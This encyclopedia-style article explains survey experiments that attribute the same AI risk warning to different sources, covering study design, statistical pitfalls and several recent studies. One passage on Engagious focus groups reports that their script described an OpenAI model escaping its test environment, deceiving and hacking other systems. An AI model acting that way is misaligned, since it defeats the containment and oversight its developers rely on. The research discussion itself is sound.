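# Experiments varying the attributed source of identical AI risk warnings

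## How a source-attribution experiment works

A source-attribution experiment is a survey experiment in which researchers show several groups of people the same message, attribute it to a different source for each group, and compare the groups' answers. Psychologists have studied persuasion this way since the mid-twentieth century. Applied to AI, the method tests whether a warning worries people more, or wins more support for regulation, when it is attributed to a scientist than when it is attributed to a company, a government or a journalist.

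Public reactions to real warnings cannot show how the source affects people's responses, because real warnings rarely have a single kind of speaker. In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two university scientists with Turing Awards, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These people are also hard to classify. The Center listed Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) referred to top AI scientists, while the German broadcaster DW titled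 its report *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

If the statement changed some minds, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the scientists and how much to the executives, because both groups signed the same sentence and the public heard from them on the same day. Comparing people who saw the "scientists" headline with people who saw the "executives" headline would not help, because those readers chose their own news and probably differ in nationality, politics and prior interest in AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in a survey that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but these figures do not show how much any signatory influenced opinion. When a reader of a follow-up survey suggested that AI risk needed a more varied set of messengers, the organisation's researchers replied that an experiment on this would be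 relatively straightforward to run.

### The design

The researchers first write one text that could plausibly come from any speaker in the study, because participants will notice a mismatch and react to it. The researchers then write the attributions, for example "Scientists who study AI warn that..." and "Executives of AI companies warn that...", and keep everything after those words identical.

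Next, a computer randomly assigns each participant to one of several groups, or arms. One arm reads the warning attributed to the scientists, and another reads the same warning attributed to the executives. A control group reads either no warning or an unrelated text. Some researchers add an arm that, unlike the control group, reads the warning but sees no source named.

Finally, all participants answer the same questions. For AI warnings, these usually measure how worried participants are about the risk in the text (concern), how far they favour a measure such as regulating AI companies (policy support), and how believable they find the speaker or the message (credibility). Researchers can ask about credibility only in the groups that saw a speaker or message. Many also ask who the speaker was, to check that participants noticed.

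In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before reading a message about it. Asking for agreement beforehand lets researchers measure how far each person moved, so that large existing differences between people don't obscure the comparison between groups. One group was told that the message came from an expert AI model, a second that it came from a human policy expert, and a third saw no such label. Participants also had to pick a numbered model or expert from a set, which made the attribution hard to miss. Labeling the message as AI-generated did not reduce its persuasive effect.

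Random assignment lets researchers interpret the results causally. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for researchers, treats random assignment as the defining feature of the method. Before anyone reads anything, the arms are alike on average in age, politics, knowledge of AI and trust in scientists, and in traits that nobody thought to measure. If the arms then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what the researchers showed them. Some chance differences remain, but they shrink as the arms grow. Mutz's *Population-Based Survey Experiments* (2011) adds the advantage that participants need not come to a laboratory, so researchers can combine random assignment with a representative sample of a population.

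### Message effect and source effect

A source-attribution experiment can measure two effects, which are easily misreported as each other. The message effect is the difference in an outcome between people who saw a message and the control group. The source effect is the difference in that outcome between people who saw the message attributed to one speaker and people who saw it attributed to another.

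In an invented example, participants rate their concern about AI from 0 to 100. The mean is 60 in the control group, 66 when the warning is attributed to a scientist and 64 when it is attributed to an executive. Each difference between two groups has a standard error of 1.5, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

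| Comparison | Kind of effect | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist minus control | Message effect | 6 | about 3 to 9 |
| Executive minus control | Message effect | 4 | about 1 to 7 |
| Scientist minus executive | Source effect | 2 | about −1 to 5 |

Both warnings worked. The last interval runs from a small advantage for the executive to a sizeable one for the scientist, so we can't conclude either that the source made no difference or that scientists are more persuasive.

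A subtler mistake is to infer a difference between sources from their separate comparisons with the control group. Suppose both warnings do slightly worse, with means of 64 for the scientist and 62 for the executive, while the control group stays at 60. The scientist's message effect is now 4, with an interval that excludes zero, and the executive's is 2, with an interval that includes it. These results don't show that only the scientist was persuasive, because the direct comparison between the two sources still gives a difference of 2, with an interval of about −1 to 5.

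Expressing these numbers in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are, also lets readers compare studies that use different scales. If answers on the invented scale have an SD of 25, the source effect of 2 points is 0.08 SD. A standard error of 1.5 points would then require about 560 people in each arm, which suggests why statistical power is a problem in this kind of research.

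### The experiment of Hovland and Weiss

The design goes back to the Yale psychologists Hovland and Weiss. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), they gave students in a history course identical articles attributed to sources the students trusted or distrusted. The students first filled in what appeared to be a general opinion survey, in which they also rated the trustworthiness of many authors and publications. Five days later, one of the experimenters came as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles, on the sale of antihistamines without prescription, the feasibility of atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of an author or periodical.

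Some students saw the article on submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy. Hovland and Weiss wrote a version for and a version against each proposition, and used both kinds of source for both versions, so that no source was tied to one position. Every booklet contained two trusted and two distrusted sources, so each student supplied data on both sides of the comparison, whereas participants in most current surveys see only one attribution.

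Attendance was voluntary, and only 61 of the 223 students who gave usable answers at some stage came to all three sessions. The main analysis uses their 244 readings, half attributed to trusted sources and half to distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss calculated net change as the percentage of readings after which opinion had moved towards the author's position minus the percentage after which it had moved away. Net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, and this source effect of 16.4 percentage points was unlikely to be due to chance. Students had learned the facts about equally well from both, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz items correct, so the source affected whether they accepted the argument but apparently not how well they learned it.

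The same data show why credibility ratings cannot substitute for measuring attitude change. Among readers of the cinema article who had not already agreed with its author, 90.0% called the presentation fair when it was attributed to *Fortune* magazine, compared with 52.4% when it was attributed to a film-gossip columnist. Yet net opinion change on that topic was 12.9% for *Fortune* and 16.7% for the columnist. With about 30 readings per source, the small reversal in opinion means little, but the wide gap in perceived fairness clearly did not produce a matching gap in persuasion. Likewise, evidence that people find scientists more believable on AI risk does not establish that scientists change more minds.

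Hovland and Weiss lacked the neutral baseline of the modern design. They acknowledged in a footnote that their data could not show whether trusted names had made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names had made them less so, though they leaned towards the second explanation. Later evidence supports it, at least for contrasts as strong as theirs. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled decades of such experiments and found that a message from a credible source was no more persuasive than the same message with no source given. They presume that readers consider an unnamed author credible until told otherwise. If that holds for AI warnings, an arm without attribution is a valuable addition, because a scientist's warning could outperform an executive's solely because naming the executive makes the warning less persuasive.

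### How source effects fade

Four weeks later Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again, without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by a net 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. The source effect had disappeared, since opinions had now changed from their level before the articles by about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones.

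They proposed that people retain the content of an argument but stop connecting it with the person who made it. The rise for distrusted sources became known as the sleeper effect, and it proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, reported seven replications with 656 participants, using messages about health. Agreement with distrusted sources stayed flat over roughly two weeks, although the series had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. Agreement with trusted sources fell among participants who had received no counterarguments in advance. Kumkale and Albarracín's pooled figures are broadly consistent with these results. Persuasion by trusted sources declined by 0.21 SD over time. Persuasion by distrusted sources rose by 0.08 SD, but agreement also rose among people who had seen no message. A genuine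 rise appeared only under particular conditions, chiefly when attentive readers learned of the source's defects after reading the argument.

It is well established that the effect of a source's credibility fades, mostly because the trusted speaker loses an early advantage. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 studies with 4,502 participants. The average source effect was 0.35 to 0.42 SD immediately after the message, depending on the statistical model, and 0.21 to 0.23 SD about two weeks later. The effect was largest, at 0.75 SD, when people had neither an existing attitude to the subject nor much knowledge of it, and it then fell by about half.

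On the invented scale above, 0.35 SD would be almost 9 points. But these averages are probably too high a benchmark for AI warnings, because Kumkale and colleagues included only experiments that compared a credible source with a non-credible one, and they excluded those in which participants had failed to see the difference. A professor and the head of an AI company are unlikely to differ as much in credibility as Oppenheimer and *Pravda*.

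The source effect can persist when people are reminded of the speaker. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and colleagues include in their data, the effect was 0.35 SD at first. Three weeks later, it was 0.02 SD among participants who weren't reminded of the speaker and 0.75 SD among those who were. An AI survey conducted minutes after the warning will therefore tend to measure the source effect near its peak. How much of the effect would last outside the survey depends partly on whether people keep hearing the same argument from the same speakers.

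### Why a speaker might matter

Psychologists commonly divide credibility into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker will report it honestly), as *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* explains. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) illustrate a third factor, self-interest, with a used-car salesman who may know exactly what a car is worth but gains if the buyer overestimates it. Expertise determines how closely his estimates follow the true value, and bias shifts them all upwards. Bias need not involve lying, and Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, set out to show that people perceive it separately from untrustworthiness. An AI executive is harder to classify. The executive has expertise, but some readers may take a warning about the company's own product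 as an admission against interest, and others as advertising for how powerful the product is. Comparing "scientist" with "executive" changes all of these factors at once. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, raise this objection to the classical design. If readers respond differently to *The New York Times* and to a personal blog, the cause may be perceived credibility or any other difference between the two.

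## Experiments comparing scientists, companies, governments and other speakers

Comparing more than two speakers partly answers this objection. Adding a government and a newspaper to a comparison of a scientist with an AI company lets researchers check which explanation fits how the speakers rank. If a financial stake in AI puts readers off, the company should do worst. If readers mainly want technical knowledge, the company should do about as well as the scientist and better than the newspaper. Either pattern would still have more than one possible explanation, but it would rule out more of them than a single comparison can.

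Researchers have run at least two experiments of this kind on AI risk, one in the United States and one in China, but no results from either appear to be public. The remaining evidence is less direct and consists of an experiment on regulating technology companies, a survey that attached a senator's name to an AI proposal, and two studies that used well-known names in warnings of catastrophe but changed the content along with the name. No experiment appears to have shown people the same warning of human extinction under several names.

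### A US experiment on bias, jobs and language models

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, analysed US media coverage of AI and the cues that elites give the public about it. Political scientists use "elites" for politicians and other prominent people, and a cue is a signal about which position to take. Mitts and Raviv then ran an experiment within a representative US survey to test how such messages affect opinion. They preregistered it, recording their plans before collecting the data, and randomly varied both the content of the messages and their source.

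The messages dealt with racial bias in decision-making, automation in the labour market, and the social effects of large language models, all of which the media had covered prominently over the previous year. These harms are serious, but they are not catastrophes of the kind the *Statement on AI Risk* describes.

Varying content and source separately lets researchers distinguish their effects. Suppose researchers attributed a warning about racial bias to a civil rights group and a warning about lost jobs to an economist. If the economist's warning did better, they couldn't tell whether participants trusted economists more or worried more about jobs. When each speaker delivers each warning, researchers can compare speakers on the same subject. They can also check whether a speaker's advantage carries over from one subject to another. It may well not, since an economist has obvious expertise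 on automation and much less on racial bias. The disadvantage is that this design needs more groups, with three themes and four speakers requiring 12.

Mitts and Raviv assessed support for policies regulating AI using both attitudinal and quasi-behavioural measures. An attitudinal measure records what people say they favour. A quasi-behavioural measure typically offers them a small action to take within the survey, such as signing a petition. Acting takes more effort than stating support, so this second measure may distinguish committed supporters from people who merely agree. Using both also helps show whether a source effect appears only in answers to opinion questions.

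Mitts and Raviv present the study as evidence on whether debate about AI could become politicised. But their abstract does not name the speakers or give the number of participants or the results, and no full paper, preregistration or slides appear to be available. The study therefore provides no usable evidence on whether scientists, companies and politicians differ in their influence on opinion about AI.

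### Six sources on Weibo

The widest comparison of speakers comes from China. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an online experiment from April 2026 with 638 Chinese adults from the Wenjuanxing survey panel. Checks for inattention, implausible response times and identical answers to successive questions excluded three participants, leaving 635. Each participant saw a mock Weibo post that described a risk from AI. Weibo is a Chinese social network similar to X.

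Zhang randomly varied the post's source and whether the risk was visible or invisible. The source was AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or science "key opinion leaders", a term for influencers. This made 12 groups of about 53 people each, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was larger than half a standard deviation. Combining the visible and invisible versions gives about 106 people per source.

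The public description of the dataset doesn't define visible and invisible risks or reproduce the posts. A visible risk might be a crash involving a self-driving car, and an invisible one a hidden bias in software that screens job applicants, but these are guesses. It is therefore unclear whether any participant read about a catastrophic risk. The distinction is still sensible to test, because people have to rely on others to judge dangers they cannot observe, so one would expect the source to matter more when the risk is invisible. Researchers would test this by comparing the gap between two sources for visible risks with the gap for invisible ones. If, hypothetically, scientists scored 0.2 points higher than companies on visible risks and 0.6 points higher on invisible ones, the effect being tested would be the difference of 0.4 points.

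Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds before they could continue. This made them more likely to read the text and notice the source, and it gave every source the same amount of attention. On Weibo, people can scroll past an official announcement and stop for an influencer they like. Some of a speaker's influence presumably comes from getting people to read at all, which an experiment with forced viewing does not measure.

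Zhang measured trust in AI and trust in science before and after the post. Participants rated their trust in science from 0 to 100. The other attitude questions, including how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI, used 7-point scales. The survey also asked how often they used AI, how they used social media and how relevant they found the subject. The listed measures do not include support for regulation, so even the full results may not show whether any speaker increases support for policy.

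Zhang measures trust in science twice, which makes it possible to test whether a warning changes trust in the people who give it. Most source experiments don't test this. Scientists who warn about AI could seem responsible, or they could seem alarmist and lose some trust. Zhang also measures trust in AI. A reader who distrusts AI has reason both to doubt an AI speaker and to believe its warning. Measuring trust in AI beforehand would let researchers see which reaction is stronger.

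Participants in all 12 cells saw a warning, so the experiment has no control group. If trust in AI fell after the post, some of the fall might have happened anyway, because people sometimes change their answer when asked the same question twice. This problem affects every cell in the same way, so comparisons between sources remain valid, but Zhang cannot estimate the effect of the warning itself. Every post also named a source, so the experiment cannot show whether one source made the warning more persuasive or another made it less so. Hovland and Weiss acknowledged the same ambiguity in 1951.

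If the source made no difference and a researcher tested all 15 possible pairs of the six sources at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one falsely significant result would be more than a third. An analysis of variance, one of the methods Zhang lists, reduces this risk by first testing whether the six averages differ by more than chance would explain. That test doesn't identify which sources differ, so the individual comparisons still need a stricter threshold or a prediction made in advance.

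Zhang also lists mediation analysis. In this kind of model, the source changes how credible the information seems, and credibility changes another outcome, such as fear. The estimated indirect effect is the effect of the source on credibility multiplied by the association between credibility and fear among people who saw the same source. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the effect on credibility but not of the association with fear, because participants were not randomly assigned to find the post credible. Someone who already feared AI may have believed the post for that reason. A significant indirect effect would therefore be weak evidence that scientists frighten people more by being more credible, and directly comparing fear between sources would be more informative.

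Zhang published the data and a codebook in June 2026 to support the analyses in a manuscript. The manuscript does not appear to have been published, and the dataset's description contains no findings, so how the six sources rank is unknown. But other researchers can calculate the source effects from the data.

### The United Nations, a campaign group and a regulator

The closest comparison with published results concerns large technology companies in general. In *Can IOs influence attitudes about regulating “Big Tech”?*, Chapman and Li (2023) tested whether international organisations (IOs) can change American opinion on regulating these companies. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,200 people through the polling firm YouGov in July 2021. Participants read one of six versions of a short news story or, in the control group, no story.

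The story quoted the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the Right to Privacy, the London-based campaign group Privacy International, or a spokesperson for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Each speaker appeared in two versions of the story, one about threats to the human right to privacy and one about monopolies. Within each version, only the speaker's identity changed, which was given in the headline, beside the quotation and in the closing call for action. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that big technology firms in the US needed stricter regulation. They also said whether they would change their privacy settings, read more about digital privacy or stop using services with unsatisfactory policies.

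In the full sample, Chapman and Li found no significant differences in support for regulation between any of the groups, including the control group. Support was highest among people who read the UN rapporteur's human rights story and lowest among those who read either of the other two human rights stories or the UN's story about monopolies. When Chapman and Li grouped the UN and Privacy International together as international sources, average support among their readers was similar to that among readers of the FTC's stories.

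This is weak evidence that the speaker makes no difference. Of the 1,200 participants, 850 agreed or strongly agreed with stricter regulation, so support had little room to rise, as Chapman and Li point out. Everyone, including the control group, had also read an introduction that mentioned recent concerns about technology firms and listed possible regulations. If that introduction raised support, the experiment would underestimate the effect of the stories. And with seven groups of roughly 170 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 SD or more between two groups, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD.

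Experiments on AI would face the same ceiling effect, probably with even less room for support to rise. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% agreed that AI companies should have to disclose the safety tests of their most powerful systems, and 89% wanted independent review of those systems. No speaker can raise such figures by much. Researchers would do better to ask about measures that divide people, or to ask how strongly participants favour a measure and what they would give up for it.

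Chapman and Li suggest that the averages may also have been similar because participants did not treat the speaker and the message as independent. A UN rapporteur is a natural person to invoke human rights. In the FTC story, a US competition agency urged governments to respect an international covenant on civil and political rights, which may have struck readers as odd. A speaker's apparent influence can therefore depend on the text. Researchers who wrote a technical warning about AI and attributed it to a scientist and a government minister would have the same problem, since the scientist might do better only because the text sounded like something a scientist would write. Testing each speaker with several texts would help show whether this had happened.

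A smaller flaw is that the stories introduced Privacy International differently. The group was dedicated to promoting digital privacy in the human rights version and technology regulation in the monopoly version, so the stories differed in the campaigners' stated purpose as well as in the argument. This doesn't affect comparisons between speakers within one framing, but it shows how easily an attribution can carry extra information.

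Chapman and Li were mainly interested in whether different people respond to different speakers. They scored each participant's internationalism from 0 to 5 using five questions, on world affairs, trade, immigration, military allies and multilateral institutions, and treated scores of 3 or more as high. International sources had the largest effect among people with high scores and among those on the political left. People with low scores were more likely to respond to the FTC. If the UN's name attracts some readers and repels others, the two reactions can cancel out and leave an average effect near zero, even though the source affects both groups.

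This explanation is plausible, and Chapman and Li predicted much of it before they saw the data, but one of their comparisons can't establish it. Among people who had read an international source, they found a significant difference between those with high and low internationalism scores. Internationalists may favour regulation more whichever source they read, because their politics also tend to differ from other people's. To show that internationalism changes the effect of the source, researchers would have to calculate that effect separately for each group, for example as the difference between the UN and FTC versions, and test whether the two effects differ. With so few people in each cell, such a test can detect only a large difference.

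In another analysis, Chapman and Li kept only the participants who had correctly answered questions about the story. The difference between the two framings grew but remained insignificant. Excluding inattentive people in this way can undo the benefit of random assignment. The UN is more famous than Privacy International, so a half-attentive reader may be more likely to remember it. The people who pass the check would then be less attentive on average in the UN group, and the groups would no longer be alike. The same thing could happen in an AI experiment that compares OpenAI with an obscure research institute. Researchers should first compare all participants as originally assigned.

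### A senator's name

Verasight's June 2026 survey also included a small experiment on attribution. It asked whether AI companies should have to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, an idea from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Verasight randomly assigned participants to a question that named Sanders or to one that didn't. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. Among Republicans, it was 48% and 59%.

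If half of the participants saw each question, the survey's published margin of error implies a 95% interval of about 0 to 10 percentage points for the overall drop. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, the interval for their 11-point drop would be about 1 to 21 points. Republicans would then account for most of the overall drop, and the name would have reduced support among everyone else by only about 2 points on average.

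Verasight tested a policy proposal that contained no warning about a risk, and compared naming Sanders as the speaker with naming no one. The result therefore shows only that a partisan name may reduce support for an AI policy among the other party's voters, and not how Sanders would compare with a scientist or an executive. Participants may also have used the name to infer what kind of proposal it was. Someone who knows little about public stock funds could reasonably infer from Sanders's name that this one was part of a wider left-wing programme, and oppose it for that reason without distrusting him.

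### Famous names and catastrophic risk

Two studies paired well-known speakers with warnings of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four passages to read. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) One passage, by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, summarised the fear that AI systems will not do what people want. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focuses on technologies other than AI. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a vivid scenario for the near future. The fourth, the baseline, was an article by the *WIRED* journalist Will Knight about a method for blocking malicious uses of AI. It mentioned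 neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

Because the assignment was random, the survey can show whether experts react differently to the four passages, but not whether they react to the authors, since every author came with a different text. If Russell's passage did better than Aschenbrenner's, the reason might be Russell's standing, the calmer tone or the argument itself. Only the passages about AI catastrophe are even roughly comparable, and Knight's isn't one of them. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing each passage under several names, as Hovland and Weiss did with their articles. However, AI experts might recognise such famous texts, so researchers would probably have to write new ones.

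*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to record their moment-to-moment reactions as they listened to a message. In the first round, they heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

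Before the second round, Engagious removed the three executives from the script and described a recent incident instead. An OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment, behaved deceptively, and hacked other systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect and that participants no longer found catastrophic risks implausible.

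These results do not show that executives are poor messengers for conservatives. The second script replaced an appeal to authority with an account of an event, rather than attributing the original warning to somebody else, so a scientist's name might have done just as badly as the executives' names. Engagious also added an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Nobody randomly assigned participants to one script or the other, and Engagious gives no scores or numbers of participants.

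The first-round reactions also do not show why liberals and conservatives differed. Conservatives may have distrusted the executives, or they may have found catastrophe implausible whoever predicted it. The script also presented Musk, Altman and Amodei together, although the three have very different public reputations. An experiment could separate these explanations by attributing the same sentence to each executive, to a scientist and to no one, and measuring participants' politics beforehand.

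In the first round, Engagious observed that participants supported six policy measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This matters for choosing what to measure because, if the pattern holds more widely, a speaker could make people much more afraid of AI and still add little to their support for regulating it.

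## Scientist or journalist as the source of an environmental warning about AI

One experiment on AI has published results for the same warning from two sources, though the warning was about electricity use and carbon emissions rather than catastrophe. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied both the content of a short text about AI and whether it named a scientist or a journalist as its source. The study was preregistered, and its main analysis covers 2,142 Americans. They conclude that the choice of source had minimal impact. The evidence for this is good for beliefs about the environment but much weaker for support for regulation, and the two sources were more alike than the labels "scientist" and "journalist" suggest.

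### Four messages and a control group

Brodeur and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted information from scientists, social media and news media. A computer then randomly assigned them to one of four messages or to a control group that read nothing. After exclusions, each group had 426 to 431 people.

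The negative message described growing concern about the energy consumption of technologies such as ChatGPT. It said that using AI for every Google search would consume 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland. It also said that AI's worldwide consumption could rise by 85 to 134 terawatt-hours, comparable to the annual needs of the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden, and that this would make climate change harder to limit. The positive message described AI as a way to save energy in American buildings. It said that AI alone could lower their energy use by about 8% by 2050, and that AI combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power could cut energy use by 40% and carbon emissions by up to 90%.

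Each message had two versions, each naming its source in two places. One version of the negative message attributed the figures to "an analysis recently published by a scientist" and the worldwide projection to "the scientist". The other attributed the figures to "a recent news article" and the projection to "the news". The positive message referred either to "a recent scientific study" and "the scientists" or to a news article. Each version also linked to a matching source.

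The positive and negative messages differ in scope, since one covers only buildings and the other covers AI in general. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which complicates comparisons between good and bad news. It does not affect the comparison between scientist and news article, because the claims and figures stay the same within each pair.

### Beliefs about the environment and humanity

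Participants rated their belief about AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The negative message lowered ratings relative to the control group by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 points when it came from a news article. The positive message raised them by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively.

Average answers differed by about 50 points between the positive and negative messages, while changing the source made a difference of 2 points for the negative message and 0.3 points for the positive one. The published standard errors imply that answers in the control group had an SD of about 60 points, so the negative message had an effect of about 0.5 SD and the source had an effect of 0.03 SD or less.

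However, this comparison favours content, because the two messages made opposite claims and backed them with a series of striking numbers, whereas the two attributions differed by a few words. Participants who had read a message also rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, what it said about AI's impact on the environment. Soon afterwards they rated their own belief on a scale with the same range, and some may have repeated their first answer. That would exaggerate the message effect, because the control group never answered the first question. It could also hide a small source effect if people in both attribution groups repeated the same number.

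Participants may also have started out unusually favourable to AI. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), a national survey of 3,154 adults, found that Americans were nearly twice as likely to expect AI to hurt the environment as to help it. Brodeur and colleagues describe their sample as representative, but its control group leaned slightly towards expecting AI to help the environment. This contrast is only suggestive because the two surveys used different questions. Still, a warning might change fewer minds among people who already expect harm.

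The negative message also affected views of AI beyond its electricity use. In the control group, the average rating of AI's effect on humanity was 32.8 on the same scale. The warning about electricity lowered this rating by 10.1 points when it came from a scientist and by 10.9 points when it came from a news article. The positive message had no significant effect on it, perhaps because people infer little about humanity's future from more efficient office buildings. Participants who read the negative message also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives and work, by between 5 and 6 points, but these two results are not significant without the control variables.

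### Support for regulation

Participants also rated how far they agreed that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation. The control group averaged 41.7, and the negative message raised support by 5.4 points when its two versions were combined. This increase is significant in the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues had planned, which counts only a change in the predicted direction (p = 0.027), but narrowly misses significance in a two-sided test (p = 0.053). The effect on policy support was about 0.1 SD, or about a fifth of the message's effect on beliefs about the environment (half an SD).

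Brodeur and colleagues report in their main text that the scientist's warning raised support by 7.6 points, a significant effect. They give the estimate for the same warning from a news article only in the appendix, where the effect is 3.3 points and not significant (two-sided p = 0.32).

Compared with the control group, the scientist's warning raised support for regulation by an estimated 7.6 points and the news article's by 3.3. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the source mattered. The difference between the two, which is the source effect, is 4.3 points. Its standard error is about 3.2 points, the same as for each of the two estimates, because the groups are about the same size. (Adding up the errors of the two estimates would overstate the uncertainty, since both use the same control group and its chance error cancels out.) The 95% interval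 for the source effect runs from about −2 to 11 points, and the p-value is about 0.18. The scientist may well have been more persuasive, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

Results like these are common even when two treatments work equally well. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used and can be highly misleading*, considered medical trials in which researchers test each group separately for improvement over its starting point. If both treatments have the same effect, and each group has a 50% chance of showing a significant improvement, exactly one group will show one in half of all trials. Someone who treats that as proof that the treatments differ will be wrong half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

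The electricity experiment was close to this worst case. If both versions had truly raised support by 5.4 points, each would have had roughly an even chance of passing the one-sided test. The two results were more likely to agree because the versions shared a control group, but exactly one would still have passed in about a third of repetitions.

Trained researchers make this mistake often. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, researchers compared two effects and could have made the mistake, and in 79 of those they did.

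Brodeur and colleagues' other results illustrate this problem. The table gives the effects of the negative message in points on a scale from −100 to 100. "Subsidies" means government support for AI-enabled heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect from scientist | Effect from news article | Significant compared with control (two-sided) | Scientist minus news, 95% interval |
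|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 | Both | −6 to 10 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.1 | −10.9 | Both | −6 to 8 |
| AI's effect on own life | −4.8 | −6.5 | News only | −4 to 8 |
| AI's effect on own work | −4.2 | −7.3 | News only | −3 to 9 |
| Stricter regulation | 7.6 | 3.3 | Scientist only | −2 to 11 |
| Subsidies | −4.5 | −8.1 | News only | −3 to 11 |

Every interval in the last column includes zero, so there is no clear difference between the sources to explain. It would be a mistake to conclude from significance alone that scientists influence opinion on regulation while news articles influence opinion on subsidies, work and personal life. Brodeur and colleagues come close to this mistake when they write that the effects on life and work were especially clear for the news article. They cite the separate p-values for each source, although the differences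 between the sources were only 1.7 and 3.0 points.

The positive message also casts doubt on the idea that scientists have a special influence on support for regulation. It lowered support by 6.0 points when it came from a news article and by 2.5 points when it came from scientists. Scientists were therefore more persuasive than the news article only when the news about AI was bad. Averaged over both messages, scientists moved people towards the message by 0.4 points more than the news article did, with an interval of about −4 to 5.

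### The direct test of the messenger

Brodeur and colleagues compared the two sources directly, having preregistered the hypothesis that the source would change the messages' effects on five outcomes: beliefs about the environment, future use of chatbots, preference for an AI-enabled thermostat, support for regulation and support for subsidies. They report that the source mattered for only one of the many outcomes they measured, the choice between an AI-enabled and a traditional fridge. The positive message shifted preferences towards the AI-enabled fridge by 16.8 points when it came from scientists and by 7.7 points when it came from a news article (a difference of 9.0 points, p = 0.036).

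Fridges were not among the five preregistered outcomes for this test. The appendix lists 14 outcomes for each of the two messages, which allows 28 comparisons between scientist and news article. With a 5% threshold, one or two would be significant on average even if the source had no effect. The fridge result is therefore about what chance would produce.

There is some reason not to dismiss the fridge result entirely, because the scientists' version of the positive message also had the larger effect on preferences for thermostats, washing machines and security cameras. For thermostats, the difference was 8.1 points (p ≈ 0.07). But the same people rated all four products, so a chance difference between the groups would tend to appear in all four answers. Even if the effect is real, it concerns people who read the positive message, and there was no comparable difference in fridge preferences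 between the two versions of the warning.

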